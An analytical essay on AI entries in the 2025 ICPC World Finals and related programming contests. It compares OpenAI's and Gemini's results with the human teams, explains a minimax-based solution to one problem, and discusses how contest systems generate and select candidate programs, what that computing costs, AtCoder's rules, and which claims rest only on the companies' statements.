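The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its IOI score. This time two companies reported results on the same problems. OpenAI's system solved all twelve and Google DeepMind's solved ten. St. Petersburg State University, the best of the 139 university teams, solved eleven.

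DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that Google already offered to subscribers in a lighter form. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the model competed online, started ten minutes after the human teams and had the same five hours.

OpenAI's entry combined GPT-5, which was already public, with an unreleased experimental reasoning model. The company sent a small team to Baku. *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), drawing on an interview with research lead Ahmed El-Kishky, reports that the team held a dry run a week earlier and spent long nights getting everything to work.

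Here are both exhibition entries beside the four teams that won gold. The human figures come from the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025):

| Entry | Solved | Total time (minutes) | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | not needed for its rank | 20 |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 | 21 |
| Gemini | 10 | 677 | 17 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 | 11 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 | 18 |
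| Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 | 15 |

Nobody else solved twelve problems, so OpenAI's system would have come first however long it took. Gemini's place depends on the tie-breaker.

### Gemini's hypothetical second place

DeepMind says that Gemini would have come second among the university teams. Gemini solved ten problems, fewer than St. Petersburg and more than Tsinghua. Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong also solved ten, but Gemini's total time of 677 minutes was 439 less than Tokyo's, so it would have ranked above both. If OpenAI's system had also been ranked, Gemini would have come third.

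This assumes that DeepMind calculated total time as the ICPC does, including the 20-minute penalties for rejected attempts. For example, the submission times of Tokyo's ten accepted programs add up to 1,096 minutes, and one rejected attempt raised the total to 1,116.

Lin and Cheng call the 677 minutes a "combined total time", which might or might not include such penalties. Gemini did have some rejected attempts. A commenter in a thread started by jonathanirvings on the contest site Codeforces says it made 17 submissions and solved ten problems. If all seven extra submissions were failed attempts at problems it later solved, they would add 140 minutes. But any submissions for the two unsolved problems would add nothing.

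The late start is a second source of uncertainty. Gemini started ten minutes after the human teams, so timing its ten solutions from the human start would add ten minutes to each, or 100 minutes in total.

DeepMind's other published times allow a rough check of the 677-minute total. Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. If it solved the first eight an average of 25 minutes into the contest, their times add up to 200 minutes. The last two add at most 360, for a total of 560. That is 117 minutes short of 677, and either six rejected attempts or the late start would add about that much. DeepMind's figure therefore probably includes rejected attempts, the late start, or both, though it could include neither if Gemini solved most of the problems near the end of those periods.

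The answer doesn't affect the ranking. In the worst case, the 677 minutes include neither, and the full total is 677 + 140 + 100 = 917, still 199 minutes less than Tokyo's.

Gemini would have finished ahead of St. Petersburg if it had solved one more problem, but solving its ten faster would not have been enough. Even an eleventh solution accepted in the final minute would have raised its total to only 977, far below St. Petersburg's 1,478. Gemini had about two hours left after its tenth solution but didn't solve another problem.

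### Speed, and three people at one computer

The contest was most lopsided in its first 45 minutes, when Gemini solved eight problems and St. Petersburg solved four. St. Petersburg was the first human team to reach eight, at minute 150.

The gap then narrowed to one problem when Tsinghua solved its ninth at minute 174. Neither Tsinghua nor Gemini solved any more after that.

Penalty time makes the difference in speed look larger than it was on individual problems, because working on many problems at once lowers the total. Suppose a team and an AI system each need half an hour for each of five problems. If the team solves them one after another, it finishes at minutes 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150, for a total of 450. If the system works on all five in parallel, it finishes each at minute 30, for a total of 150.

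The human teams were between these two cases. Three students can think about three problems at once, but usually only one can write and test a program on the shared computer. Five hours of computer time spread over twelve problems is 25 minutes per problem. An AI system that runs a separate copy of itself for each problem can spend the full five hours on every one.

Computing power also affects the number of solved problems. A human team has to choose which hard problem to spend its remaining time on, but a system with enough computing power doesn't. It is fair to compare what each side could do in five hours with its own resources, but the contest doesn't compare one model with one student.

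### The problems that stopped the human teams

Most of the set was not very hard for finalists. Five of the twelve problems were solved by more than 125 teams each, while three had fewer than ten solvers between them:

| Problem | Teams that solved it | First human solution (minute) | Submissions by all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 73 | 130 |
| B | 8 | 53 | 72 |
| C | 0 | none | 4 |
| D | 138 | 14 | 170 |
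| E | 20 | 113 | 74 |
| F | 135 | 17 | 273 |
| G | 2 | 270 | 31 |
| H | 66 | 71 | 278 |
| I | 135 | 23 | 211 |
| J | 128 | 35 | 287 |
| K | 72 | 69 | 154 |
| L | 138 | 6 | 193 |

Gemini solved C. The two problems it missed appear to be B and G, which had the fewest human solvers after C. Lin and Cheng point out that Gemini and the human teams together solved all twelve, so at least one team solved each problem Gemini missed.

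Eight teams solved B: St. Petersburg, KAIST, Beijing Jiaotong, Brigham Young, Chicago, Tokyo, Seoul National and Arizona State. St. Petersburg solved it at minute 53, more than an hour and a half before anyone else. B was about a number game. A team could either work out a winning strategy or have a program play small cases and look for a pattern. The second method should suit a system that can run code, so it would be slightly surprising if Gemini missed B.

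Only two teams solved G. The National University of Singapore solved it at minute 270 with its first submission, and St. Petersburg at minute 298 with its third. It was the eleventh problem St. Petersburg solved. Without it, the team would have had ten problems and a total of 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won the championship by 24 minutes.

No university team solved Problem C, but only four of the 139 teams submitted a program for it, once each: Beijing Jiaotong, Tsinghua, Belgrade and the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City. Others may have worked on it without submitting anything. Many probably decided early to work on other problems, which is sensible when a nearly finished solution earns nothing.

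C was clearly very hard for people in these conditions, though it is unknown how many of the strongest teams could have solved it with five hours for that problem alone. Gemini solved it within the first half hour, making it one of its quicker problems. El-Kishky told Crouse's colleagues that, in the contest as a whole, some problems were difficult for people but not so difficult for an AI, and vice versa.

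### OpenAI's twenty submissions

OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, whom Willison quotes, said that the judge accepted the system's first submission on eleven problems and its ninth on the hardest. That makes 20 submissions for twelve problems.

GPT-5 and the experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for eleven problems, and the experimental model wrote the accepted program for the last problem.

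According to Crouse, both models tried each problem several times and could test programs before the system submitted one. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, writes that GPT-5 solved eleven problems on the first attempt, which doesn't distinguish a first attempt from a first submission. The judge saw one program per problem, but the models may have written and discarded many others.

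Getting eleven out of twelve right at the first submission is still impressive, because the system had to recognise a correct program without seeing the hidden tests. Human teams can come close, however. Tokyo got nine of its ten problems right at the first submission and solved the other on its second. St. Petersburg got four of its eleven right at the first submission. Across all the teams, the judge accepted 887 of 1,877 submissions, or 47%.

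The problem that took nine submissions was almost certainly G. Rohaninejad described the problem that GPT-5 failed to solve as both the last and the most difficult. No human team solved C, but a commenter in the Codeforces thread noticed that OpenAI's system had solved it before D, H and L, so C wasn't the last. Of the remaining problems, G was by far the hardest for the human teams, only two of which solved it.

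GPT-5 therefore wrote the program for C. A public model, or at least a contest setup built around one, solved a problem that no university team solved. Another commenter wondered whether the version of GPT-5 available to ordinary users could do the same. That doubt is reasonable, because the contest system may have given the model far more computation than a subscriber gets.

The first commenter was suspicious because the system solved C first, even though L was the easiest problem by most measures. 138 teams solved L, one of them after six minutes. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI had run a separate copy of the system on every problem at once, which would also explain why many submissions came close together. This seems the better explanation. If all the runs start at the same time, nobody has to decide which problem to read first, and small differences in when the runs finish are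 weak evidence of difficulty.

Crouse reports that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt, while Rohaninejad counted nine submissions. Both can be true if, for example, GPT-5 wrote the first seven submissions and the experimental model wrote the last two, or if the "second attempt" was a long run of the model that produced several submissions.

The solution seems to have come late. The Neuron's *How OpenAI Beat Every Human Team at the World's Hardest Coding Competition* (2025), a podcast episode with El-Kishky, advertises a "dramatic last-minute solve". If that is literally true, this problem would have added about 460 minutes to OpenAI's total, 300 for the time elapsed and 160 for the eight rejected attempts. OpenAI would still have come first.

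Without that problem, OpenAI's system would have had eleven solved problems and no rejected attempts, tying St. Petersburg on problems solved. To win the tie-break, it would have needed an average solution time below about 134 minutes (1,478 divided by 11). It could probably have done that easily if most of its submissions came early.

GPT-5 shares the credit for those eleven with the experimental model, which picked the programs. The experimental model may also have been able to solve more than one problem itself. El-Kishky described GPT-5 as faster and the experimental model as more powerful, so GPT-5 may simply have finished first on the easier problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports OpenAI's interpretation that models capable of deeper reasoning and longer computation can succeed where others fail. One problem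 out of twelve is consistent with that interpretation but is weak evidence for it.

OpenAI submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge in a separate environment set up for AI. DeepMind says the ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted but did not review the system that produced them.

### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Problem C, liquid flows through a network of ducts into a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The task is to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs are full as soon as possible.

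Trying every setting is impossible because there are infinitely many. Even if each duct had only eleven positions (closed, 10% open, 20% open and so on), the number of settings for a network of 100 ducts would have 105 digits.

Here is a small invented network with two reservoirs, A and B, which hold 240 litres each. A pump delivers 100 litres a minute to station 1. The ducts leak, so only part of the liquid arrives:

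| Duct | Share that arrives |
|---|---|
| Station 1 to reservoir A | 50% |
| Station 1 to station 2 | 80% |
| Station 2 to reservoir A | 75% |
| Station 2 to reservoir B | 50% |

Sending everything to A through station 2 delivers 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 litres a minute, more than the 50 from the direct duct, but B gets nothing. Sending everything to B delivers 40 litres a minute and leaves A empty. If station 2 splits its 80 litres equally, A gets 30 and B gets 20, and B is full after 12 minutes. Both reservoirs are full only when the slower one is, so the aim is to make the smaller of the two inflows as large as possible.

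This is awkward because the two reservoirs compete for the same liquid, and which one needs a station's liquid more depends on what happens everywhere else. Gemini's program, as Lin and Cheng describe it, avoids this problem by first giving each reservoir a priority value. It then looks for the setting that delivers the largest total, with each litre weighted by the priority of the reservoir it reaches.

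For fixed priorities, the problem becomes easy. Say that A and B both have priority 0.5. The program starts at the reservoirs and works back towards the pump:

- At station 2, a litre sent to A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a litre sent to B is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A is better, so a litre at station 2 is worth 0.375.
- At station 1, a litre sent directly to A is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a litre sent to station 2 is worth 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Station 2 is better, so a litre at station 1 is worth 0.3.

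With 100 litres a minute, the best weighted total is 30. This method is called dynamic programming. The program solves a small part of the problem, stores the answer and uses it in the next part. It looks at each duct once rather than at every combination of ducts.

The setting it finds is useless by itself, since it sends everything to A. What the program needs is the right pair of priorities. Repeating the calculation for several pairs gives:

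| Priority of A | Priority of B | Best use of the liquid | Best weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | all to B | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | all to B | 28 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | A and B equally good | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | all to A | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | all to A | 36 |

Each total is an upper limit on the answer. The priorities add up to 1, so a weighted total is an average of the two inflows, and an average can't be lower than the smaller of them. If some setting gave both reservoirs at least 29 litres a minute, its weighted total would be at least 29 for every pair of priorities. But no setting gets above 28 in the second row, so this is impossible. The lowest total in the table gives the tightest limit, 24.

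A limit isn't yet a solution, and this is where the minimax theorem comes in. If *x* stands for a setting of the ducts, *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) for the two inflows, and *p* for the priority of A, then the theorem gives

max over *x* of min(*a*(*x*), *b*(*x*)) = min over *p* of max over *x* of [*p* · *a*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) · *b*(*x*)].

The left side is the original problem of making the smaller inflow as large as possible. The right side is the lowest upper limit that any choice of priorities gives. Because the two are equal, the program can solve the easier problem on the right.

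In the example, station 2 receives 80 litres a minute. If it sends 32 towards A and 48 towards B, then 32 × 0.75 = 24 litres reach A and 48 × 0.5 = 24 reach B each minute. Both reservoirs are full after ten minutes, and the upper limit shows that no other setting fills them faster.

The theorem applies because ducts can be partly open, which lets the network blend any two settings. The best answer here is a blend of 40% "all to A" and 60% "all to B". If every duct had to be fully open or fully closed, the two sides could differ, and the method could give a rate that no real setting achieves.

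The remaining task is to find the best priorities without trying them all. As the priority of A rises from 0 to 1, the weighted total first falls and then rises. A ternary search finds the lowest point by repeatedly testing two points inside the range and discarding the part beyond the one with the higher total.

With A's priority at 1/3, the best total is 26.7, and at 2/3 it is 40. The lowest total therefore can't occur at a priority above 2/3, so the program drops that third of the range. It then tests 2/9 and 4/9, gets 31.1 and 26.7, and drops everything below 2/9. Each round leaves two thirds of the range, so after 50 rounds the program has narrowed the best priority to within about two billionths.

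With three reservoirs, the program has to choose only two priorities, because they determine the third. Gemini's program used nested searches. For each value of the first priority that the outer search tested, an inner search found the best second one. Each search ran 50 rounds of two tests, so the dynamic program ran 100 × 100 = 10,000 times. A fourth reservoir would raise this to a million, so the approach is practical only with few reservoirs.

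None of these tools was new. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, and experienced contestants know dynamic programming and ternary search well. The hard step was seeing that priorities turn a problem about the whole network into a separate problem for each station. Lin and Cheng call this a "clever insight", which seems fair, although it comes more easily to someone who has seen the same trick in other problems.

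## How the systems generate, test and choose programs, and what that costs

Gemini's program for Problem C was probably one of several that the system wrote. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different program each time, and on a hard problem most are wrong. Contest systems therefore write many programs, test them and submit the few that look best.

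### From many candidates to one submission

In the earlier example, the task is to find whether any two numbers in a list of a million add up to a certain total. The system might send this problem to the model a thousand times and get back a thousand candidate programs. It then throws out those that don't compile.

The system has no access to the hidden tests, so it has to create its own. The model writes generators, which produce random inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the problem's rules. Without validators, an invalid test, such as a list longer than the problem allows, could crash a correct program. OpenAI's 2024 IOI system and NVIDIA's GenCluster both kept a test if at least 75% of the validators approved it.

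The system then runs the candidates on these tests. Here are four programs and three short lists, with a target total of 10 each time:

| Program | 3, 5, 9 | 1, 4, 6 | 2, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every pair | no | yes | yes |
| Sorts the list, then works inward from both ends | no | yes | yes |
| Lets a number pair with itself | yes | yes | yes |
| Deletes repeated numbers first | no | yes | no |

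The system doesn't have the right answers, but it can group programs whose outputs match on every test. Each list has only one right answer, so all the correct programs fall into the same group, while the wrong ones split up according to their mistakes. The tests have to be varied, because all four programs would give the same output on the middle list alone.

The first two programs are in the same group even though the first would take minutes on a million numbers. To separate them, the system needs to test them on a long list with a time limit.

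The slow program is still useful for checking faster programs on short lists, because it is so simple that it is almost certainly right. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows an early version of OpenAI's o3 doing this. The model wrote a brute-force solution alongside its fast one, ran both on small random inputs and compared the outputs, although nobody had programmed that step into a scaffold.

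When a program fails a test, the system can send the program and the failure back to the model for correction. Eventually it has to stop and choose which program to submit.

### Why a right answer in the pool isn't enough

If each candidate has a chance *p* of being right, independently of the others, all *k* candidates are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

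1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Candidates | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |

Even if a model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries, 5,000 candidates will almost certainly include a correct program.

The system still has to find a correct program among its candidates. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are correct, one submission picked at random has a 1% chance of being right, and 50 random submissions, the most the IOI allows for a problem, have only about a 40% chance of including a correct one.

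Grouping alone may not help much. Suppose the ten right programs form one group and the 990 wrong ones form 99. Submitting one program from each of 50 random groups raises the chance of including a right one from 40% without grouping to 50%. If the wrong programs formed 199 groups, the chance would fall to 25%. The large gain comes from ranking the groups well enough that the right one is near the top.

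The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so an average *p* across a contest can mislead. Ficek and colleagues tested a large NVIDIA model, Ultra-CC, on the 2025 ICPC problems. A single program from it was right 57.4% of the time on average. If that had been the chance on every problem, ten tries at each would almost certainly have solved all twelve. But with 200 candidates and ten submissions per problem in each of five rounds, the system solved an average of 9.6 problems. Its chance must have been close to zero on a few problems, and more sampling does little to solve those.

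### OpenAI's 2024 system

OpenAI's 2024 IOI entry, o1-ioi, chose its submissions with a procedure that people designed by hand. The model received each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it. The system grouped the programs by their outputs on 256 test inputs of its own, then scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, its errors on those inputs, and whether it failed the public examples. A group's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from that group, which kept the system from using all its submissions on one idea.

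OpenAI set the weights in this score by simulating earlier IOI contests and trying random combinations.

The system began with the hardest subtask of each problem and moved between subtasks in turn. Once the judge's feedback showed that a program had solved an easy subtask, the program's outputs on the easy inputs were very likely right. The system could then reject any candidate for a harder subtask that gave different answers on those inputs, without using a submission on it.

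OpenAI's live entry scored 213 points with this procedure. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362.14, just above that year's gold cut-off of about 360. The system had therefore generated programs good enough for a gold medal but did not submit enough of them. Its selection gained only 57 of the 206 points it could have added to the random score.

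Simple checks may account for much of what such a procedure adds. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1,807 without any selection and 2,214 with the full procedure. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples was enough to raise the rating to 2,092, more than two thirds of the total gain.

For the later o3 test on the same IOI problems, OpenAI dropped nearly all of this. The model was given each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs, and the system submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. The much higher score of 395.64 suggests that improving the model helped more than improving the selection procedure. The model also now did part of the checking itself, by writing brute-force tests.

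### GenCluster's tournament

GenCluster follows the same outline as o1-ioi but ranks the groups differently. It takes the program with the longest reasoning from each group, then has the model compare these programs in pairs and pick the better one. Each group goes through ten comparisons against random opponents, and the groups with the most wins rank highest. GenCluster randomises the order within each pair because models can favour a program for its position.

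Samadi and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing up to 50 submissions per problem from the same pool of 5,000 programs per subtask:

| How the system chose | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random program from each group | 406.49 |
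| Tournament, ranked by average mark from the model | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Favouring the most common answer works well when a model is usually right, but on the hardest IOI subtasks it is usually wrong, so many programs may agree only because they share the same mistake.

The worst method in the table is close to the one OpenAI used for o3 and resembles one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In that paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 500 programs per IOI problem, filtered out unusable ones and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. Long reasoning may indicate careful work in some models and confusion in others. In GenCluster, reasoning length was useful only for choosing among programs in the same group, whose outputs already matched.

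With the tournament in place, more candidates meant more points. GenCluster scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000, an average gain of about 17 points for each doubling. The first score would have earned a bronze medal and the second a gold, from the same model. (The lower score is an average of five runs, while the higher one comes from a single run.)

Without good selection, the extra programs would have been wasted. Random choice from 5,000 candidates scored less than GenCluster did with 50.

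GenCluster still failed to submit some good programs. The best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but the limit of 50 submissions applies to a whole problem, which leaves fewer than eight per subtask on average.

### Revising with feedback

In o1-ioi and GenCluster, each candidate program comes from a separate run of the model, so one with a good idea and a small bug may fail. In Gemini's system, as Lin and Cheng describe it, several agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and revise their work in light of all the attempts, so one agent might use another's idea and avoid its bug. The formula above no longer applies, because later attempts depend on earlier ones. Sharing attempts can raise the chance of success, but it can also lead every agent to the same wrong approach.

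DeepMind has not said how many agents it used, how many rounds they ran or how they chose what to submit. Ficek and colleagues describe NVIDIA's GenCorrect in full, so it gives a better idea of what revision can achieve. In each round, GenCorrect writes up to 200 programs for a problem and submits ten that differ from one another. The next round's prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs, chosen partly to keep what already works and partly to address what is missing.

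On the 2025 IOI problems, five rounds raised Ultra-CC's average score from 343.9 to 502.0. Part of this gain came from better selection. In a separate test, where the team could check all 200 programs for each subtask, the best ones added up to about 505 points. The first round therefore probably produced programs worth about 500 points, but the ten that Ultra-CC submitted earned 344. With perfect selection, one round would have scored roughly as much as five rounds of feedback did.

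Revision helped less on the ICPC problems, where Ultra-CC went from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 and then stopped improving. An ICPC rejection gives little information for fixing a program, whereas an IOI score shows which subtasks the program solved. Gemini's agents probably had to rely mostly on their own tests at the ICPC.

ICPC rules put less pressure on selection than they seem to, because penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026), a paper on AI agents that spend credits on each decision, argues that penalty time discourages careless trial and error, which is true for teams in such a tie. But *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small NVIDIA model solved ten of the 2025 problems after the contest by writing up to 1,000 programs for each and submitting those that passed a first filter. Two of the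 ten took more than 100 submissions each, which would have added over 4,000 minutes of penalty time. The entry would still have ranked fourth and earned gold, ahead of teams that solved nine problems.

### "No bespoke test-time harness"

OpenAI has disclosed only an outline of how its 2025 systems chose which programs to submit. For the ICPC, the experimental model chose from programs that it and GPT-5 had written. Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said this was done with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

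An ensemble can't run without a harness, also called a scaffold, because some code has to start the models, collect their programs, pass them to the selecting model and send its choice to the judge. If "no bespoke harness" meant no scaffold at all, it would contradict OpenAI's own description.

The important word in OpenAI's 2025 claim is probably "bespoke". Its 2024 system had subtask prompts, hand-chosen penalties and weights tuned on old IOI problems. OpenAI seems to be claiming that nobody built anything like that for the ICPC in 2025 and that a general-purpose model judged the programs instead. This is plausible, because GenCluster's tournament shows that a model can compare programs well enough to be useful, and o3 had already taken over some of the checking by early 2025.

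The claim is informative in this narrower sense, because a method not tailored to one contest is more likely to work elsewhere. But it doesn't indicate the number of candidates, because the same general-purpose scaffold could run five copies of a model or five thousand.

The judge accepted the first submission for each of eleven problems. If half the programs for each problem had been right and the system had picked one at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 2,048. If 90% had been right, it would have been 31%. This suggests that either GPT-5 was already reliable on those eleven problems, in which case a few copies might have been enough, or the experimental model was good at recognising right programs in a mixed pool. There isn't enough public information to tell which explanation is correct.

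OpenAI has said even less about how it chose which programs to submit at the IOI, other than that it used an ensemble. It has said almost nothing about its method at the 2025 AtCoder final.

### What an equal clock leaves unequal

heise online reported that everyone in the 2025 AtCoder final worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder. This is easy to misread as a limit on the AI system.

According to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Sakana AI built with AtCoder staff, contestants in these contests normally develop a program, test it locally and submit it, and AtCoder then runs it on its own machines. Equal machines matter at that stage because running time is limited. In the 2025 final, each program had two seconds per grid, so a faster processor would have let it try more wall layouts.

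The identical hardware made the submitted programs comparable, but that didn't limit the computation used to write them. A model comparable to o3 runs on specialised chips in a data centre, so it almost certainly didn't run on a contestant's computer in Tokyo. The rules on AtCoder's pages for the 2025 and 2026 heuristic finals cover matters such as the wait between submissions but set no limit on an entrant's computing power, so OpenAI could use as many chips as it liked.

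The same gap existed at the other contests. An ICPC team of three people shares one computer for five hours, which amounts to 15 hours of human work. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has published how many copies of a model its system ran, but a hypothetical 100 copies on each of twelve problems for the same five hours would use 6,000 hours of model time.

A system with 400 times a team's working hours has far less than 400 times the team's chance of solving a problem, because many of the copies it runs repeat the same idea. GenCluster needed a hundred times as many programs to gain 114 points. The extra copies do give a system a much better chance of solving a problem that needs a lucky idea.

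In its 2026 IOI run, NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. The team planned to generate 1,800 programs for each problem, with 200 in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. In earlier tests, the model had used about 84,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per program. At that rate, a day's three problems would take about 450 million tokens. A single chip would need about a week to generate that many at the speed the team measured, but the contest day lasts five hours.

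The team also compressed the model so that it wrote 3.7 times as fast, although its score on the 2025 problems, with one program per problem, fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. Because the time limit was fixed and selection worked well, more attempts by a slightly weaker model looked like the better choice.

Ficek and colleagues say that their result is not an equal-resource comparison with the students. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published the computing power or cost of its 2025 entries, so outsiders cannot tell how unequal the companies' comparisons with the students were.

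### How Sakana AI's agent spent $1,300

The best public cost figure for a live win comes from Sakana AI. Its ALE-Agent won AtCoder's four-hour heuristic contest on 14 December 2025 against 804 people, at a cost of about $1,300.

The agent's first version ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main features were prompts that included expert advice on standard optimisation techniques, and a broad search. It repeatedly took the most promising programs so far and had the model write several new versions of each at once, which kept a good idea in the search even if its first implementation scored badly.

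Imajuku and colleagues measured what each feature added on ten old AtCoder problems. AtCoder's measure of a contest result, "performance", typically runs from 0 to 3,500, and the human average is about 1,260.

| Version of the agent | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| With expert advice | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| With expert advice and broad search | 1,879 | $100.33 |

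The advice cost little and helped a little. The broad search, with about a thousand programs per problem, multiplied the cost by nine and raised the agent from average to the top 6.8% of contestants.

The agent was much stronger in short contests, where its performance averaged 2,285, compared with 1,474 on problems from long ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, which had four hours for every problem, while people had a week or two for the long ones. Making a large number of quick trials is also less of an advantage in long contests. Sakana AI estimates that a person can revise a program about a dozen times in four hours, but in two weeks people have time to test far more ideas.

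In the December problem, a program had to decide when to invest in machines that produce apples, in machines that build those machines, and so on. AtCoder's organisers expected contestants to begin with a greedy method, which takes the option that looks best at each step, or a similar search, and then refine the plan by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, though less often as time runs out. Accepting worse plans helps the program get past those that no single small change can improve.

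According to Iwata, whom Sakana AI quotes, a program could get stuck on this problem by making only small changes. The main decision was which series of machines to invest in. Moving one investment at a time to another series makes the plan worse before it gets better, so a program that makes only small changes tends to stay with its first choice. Besides making small changes, the agent's program removed large parts of the plan and rebuilt them with the greedy method. It assigned value to machines that weren't running yet, so the greedy method didn't overlook investments that pay off late.

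The agent wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked and fed the summary into the next round. It made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute in total. The calls cost around $1,000, or 21 cents each, and most of the remaining cost was for servers. The agent made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took the lead.

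Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. He thought people were still better at the greedy part, but that the agent won by combining reasoning with a vast number of trials, an advantage people don't have.

The agent cost $325 an hour, which is more than most programmers cost but not extraordinary. The 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind entries may have cost about the same or a thousand times more.

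### Whether contests should limit computing power

A rule that AtCoder (2025) issued in June 2025, a month before the final, forbids human contestants to compete this way, using scripts to generate many programs with AI and select among them by score. Its example is a script that sends the same prompt 100 times and compares the results. AtCoder feared a "pay-to-win" contest in which money or computing power influences the ranking. According to AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, the rule is preventive, and most earlier uses of AI in its contests would have been allowed. Sakana AI says the rule followed from its study with AtCoder, which produced the table above.

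Contestants may still ask a model for ideas, have it write code from a description, or resend a prompt by hand when the code has a bug. They may also use an agent that works through many steps on its own, as long as it doesn't generate several candidates, test them and choose among them. The rule mainly protects the role of human judgement. A contestant with more processors can still have an edge, because automatic tuning of a program's settings is allowed if no generative AI is involved.

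The generate-and-select method described in this section is almost exactly what AtCoder forbids its contestants to use. Sakana AI's agent took part by special permission, and OpenAI's system was an exhibition entry. The rule exists to keep a contest between people fair, and an exhibition entry can't take anyone's prize, so these exceptions are consistent with it. But an AI system in these contests may have had a method that its human opponents were not allowed to use.

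The argument for limiting an AI entry's budget, or at least knowing it, is that a score otherwise combines the quality of the model with the amount spent running it. GenCluster's bronze and gold scores came from the same model with different numbers of candidates, so a company could go from bronze to gold in a year without improving its model. Cost also determines who can use a system. One that solves a problem for $10 is useful to many programmers, but very few could afford one that needs $100,000.

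One argument for letting a contest test the best a system can do is that costs fall. GenCluster generated about 195,000 programs to score 446.75 on the 2025 IOI problems, using 7.3 billion tokens to write them and as many again for its tournament. Less than a year later, Ficek and colleagues averaged 468.2 on the same problems with at most 6,000 programs from Nano-CC, a small model that activates only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Some of that progress may come from working repeatedly on one set of problems, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 97% drop in the number of programs.

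Also, some problems need solving only once. If a program saves a shipping company millions, it hardly matters whether finding it cost $100 or $10,000.

A fair limit would be hard to set. A cap in dollars would favour companies that own their chips, and a cap on the number of programs would favour models that spend longer on each one. The equivalent limit for a person with twenty years of practice is also unclear.

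Publishing how much computing power a system used avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't diminish a demonstration of peak ability, and it lets others judge how much of the result came from computing power. This matters most when comparing two systems. OpenAI's system solved twelve problems and Gemini solved ten in the same contest, under the same five-hour limit, but if one company used a hundred times as much computing power as the other, that could explain the difference, rather than a better model.

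## What the organisers checked and what rests on the companies' word

Outsiders have to take the companies' word for more than computing power. A company that reports competing under contest conditions is making up to six claims at once:

- the programs earned their score on the hidden tests
- the system kept to the time and submission limits
- nobody helped it
- it had no internet access
- the model that the company names did the work
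- nobody trained that model specifically for the contest

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, the judge would have returned the same verdicts if an engineer had picked which programs to submit.

The evidence for each claim may be a judge's record, an observation by the organiser's staff, material the company has published, or only the company's statement.

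| Claim | OpenAI at AtCoder, 2025 | OpenAI at the IOI | OpenAI at the ICPC | Gemini at the ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the hidden tests | judge's record, in public standings | judge's record | judge's record | judge's record; published programs |
| Time and submission limits | judge's record | judge's record | judge's record | judge's record, with a start ten minutes late |
| No human help | press reports | company's statement | company's statement, with a team onsite | no explicit claim |
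| No internet access | no known claim | company's statement | company's statement | no explicit claim |
| The named model did the work | no model named | company's statement | company's statement | company's statement |
| No contest-specific training | company's statement | company's statement | company's statement | no such claim |

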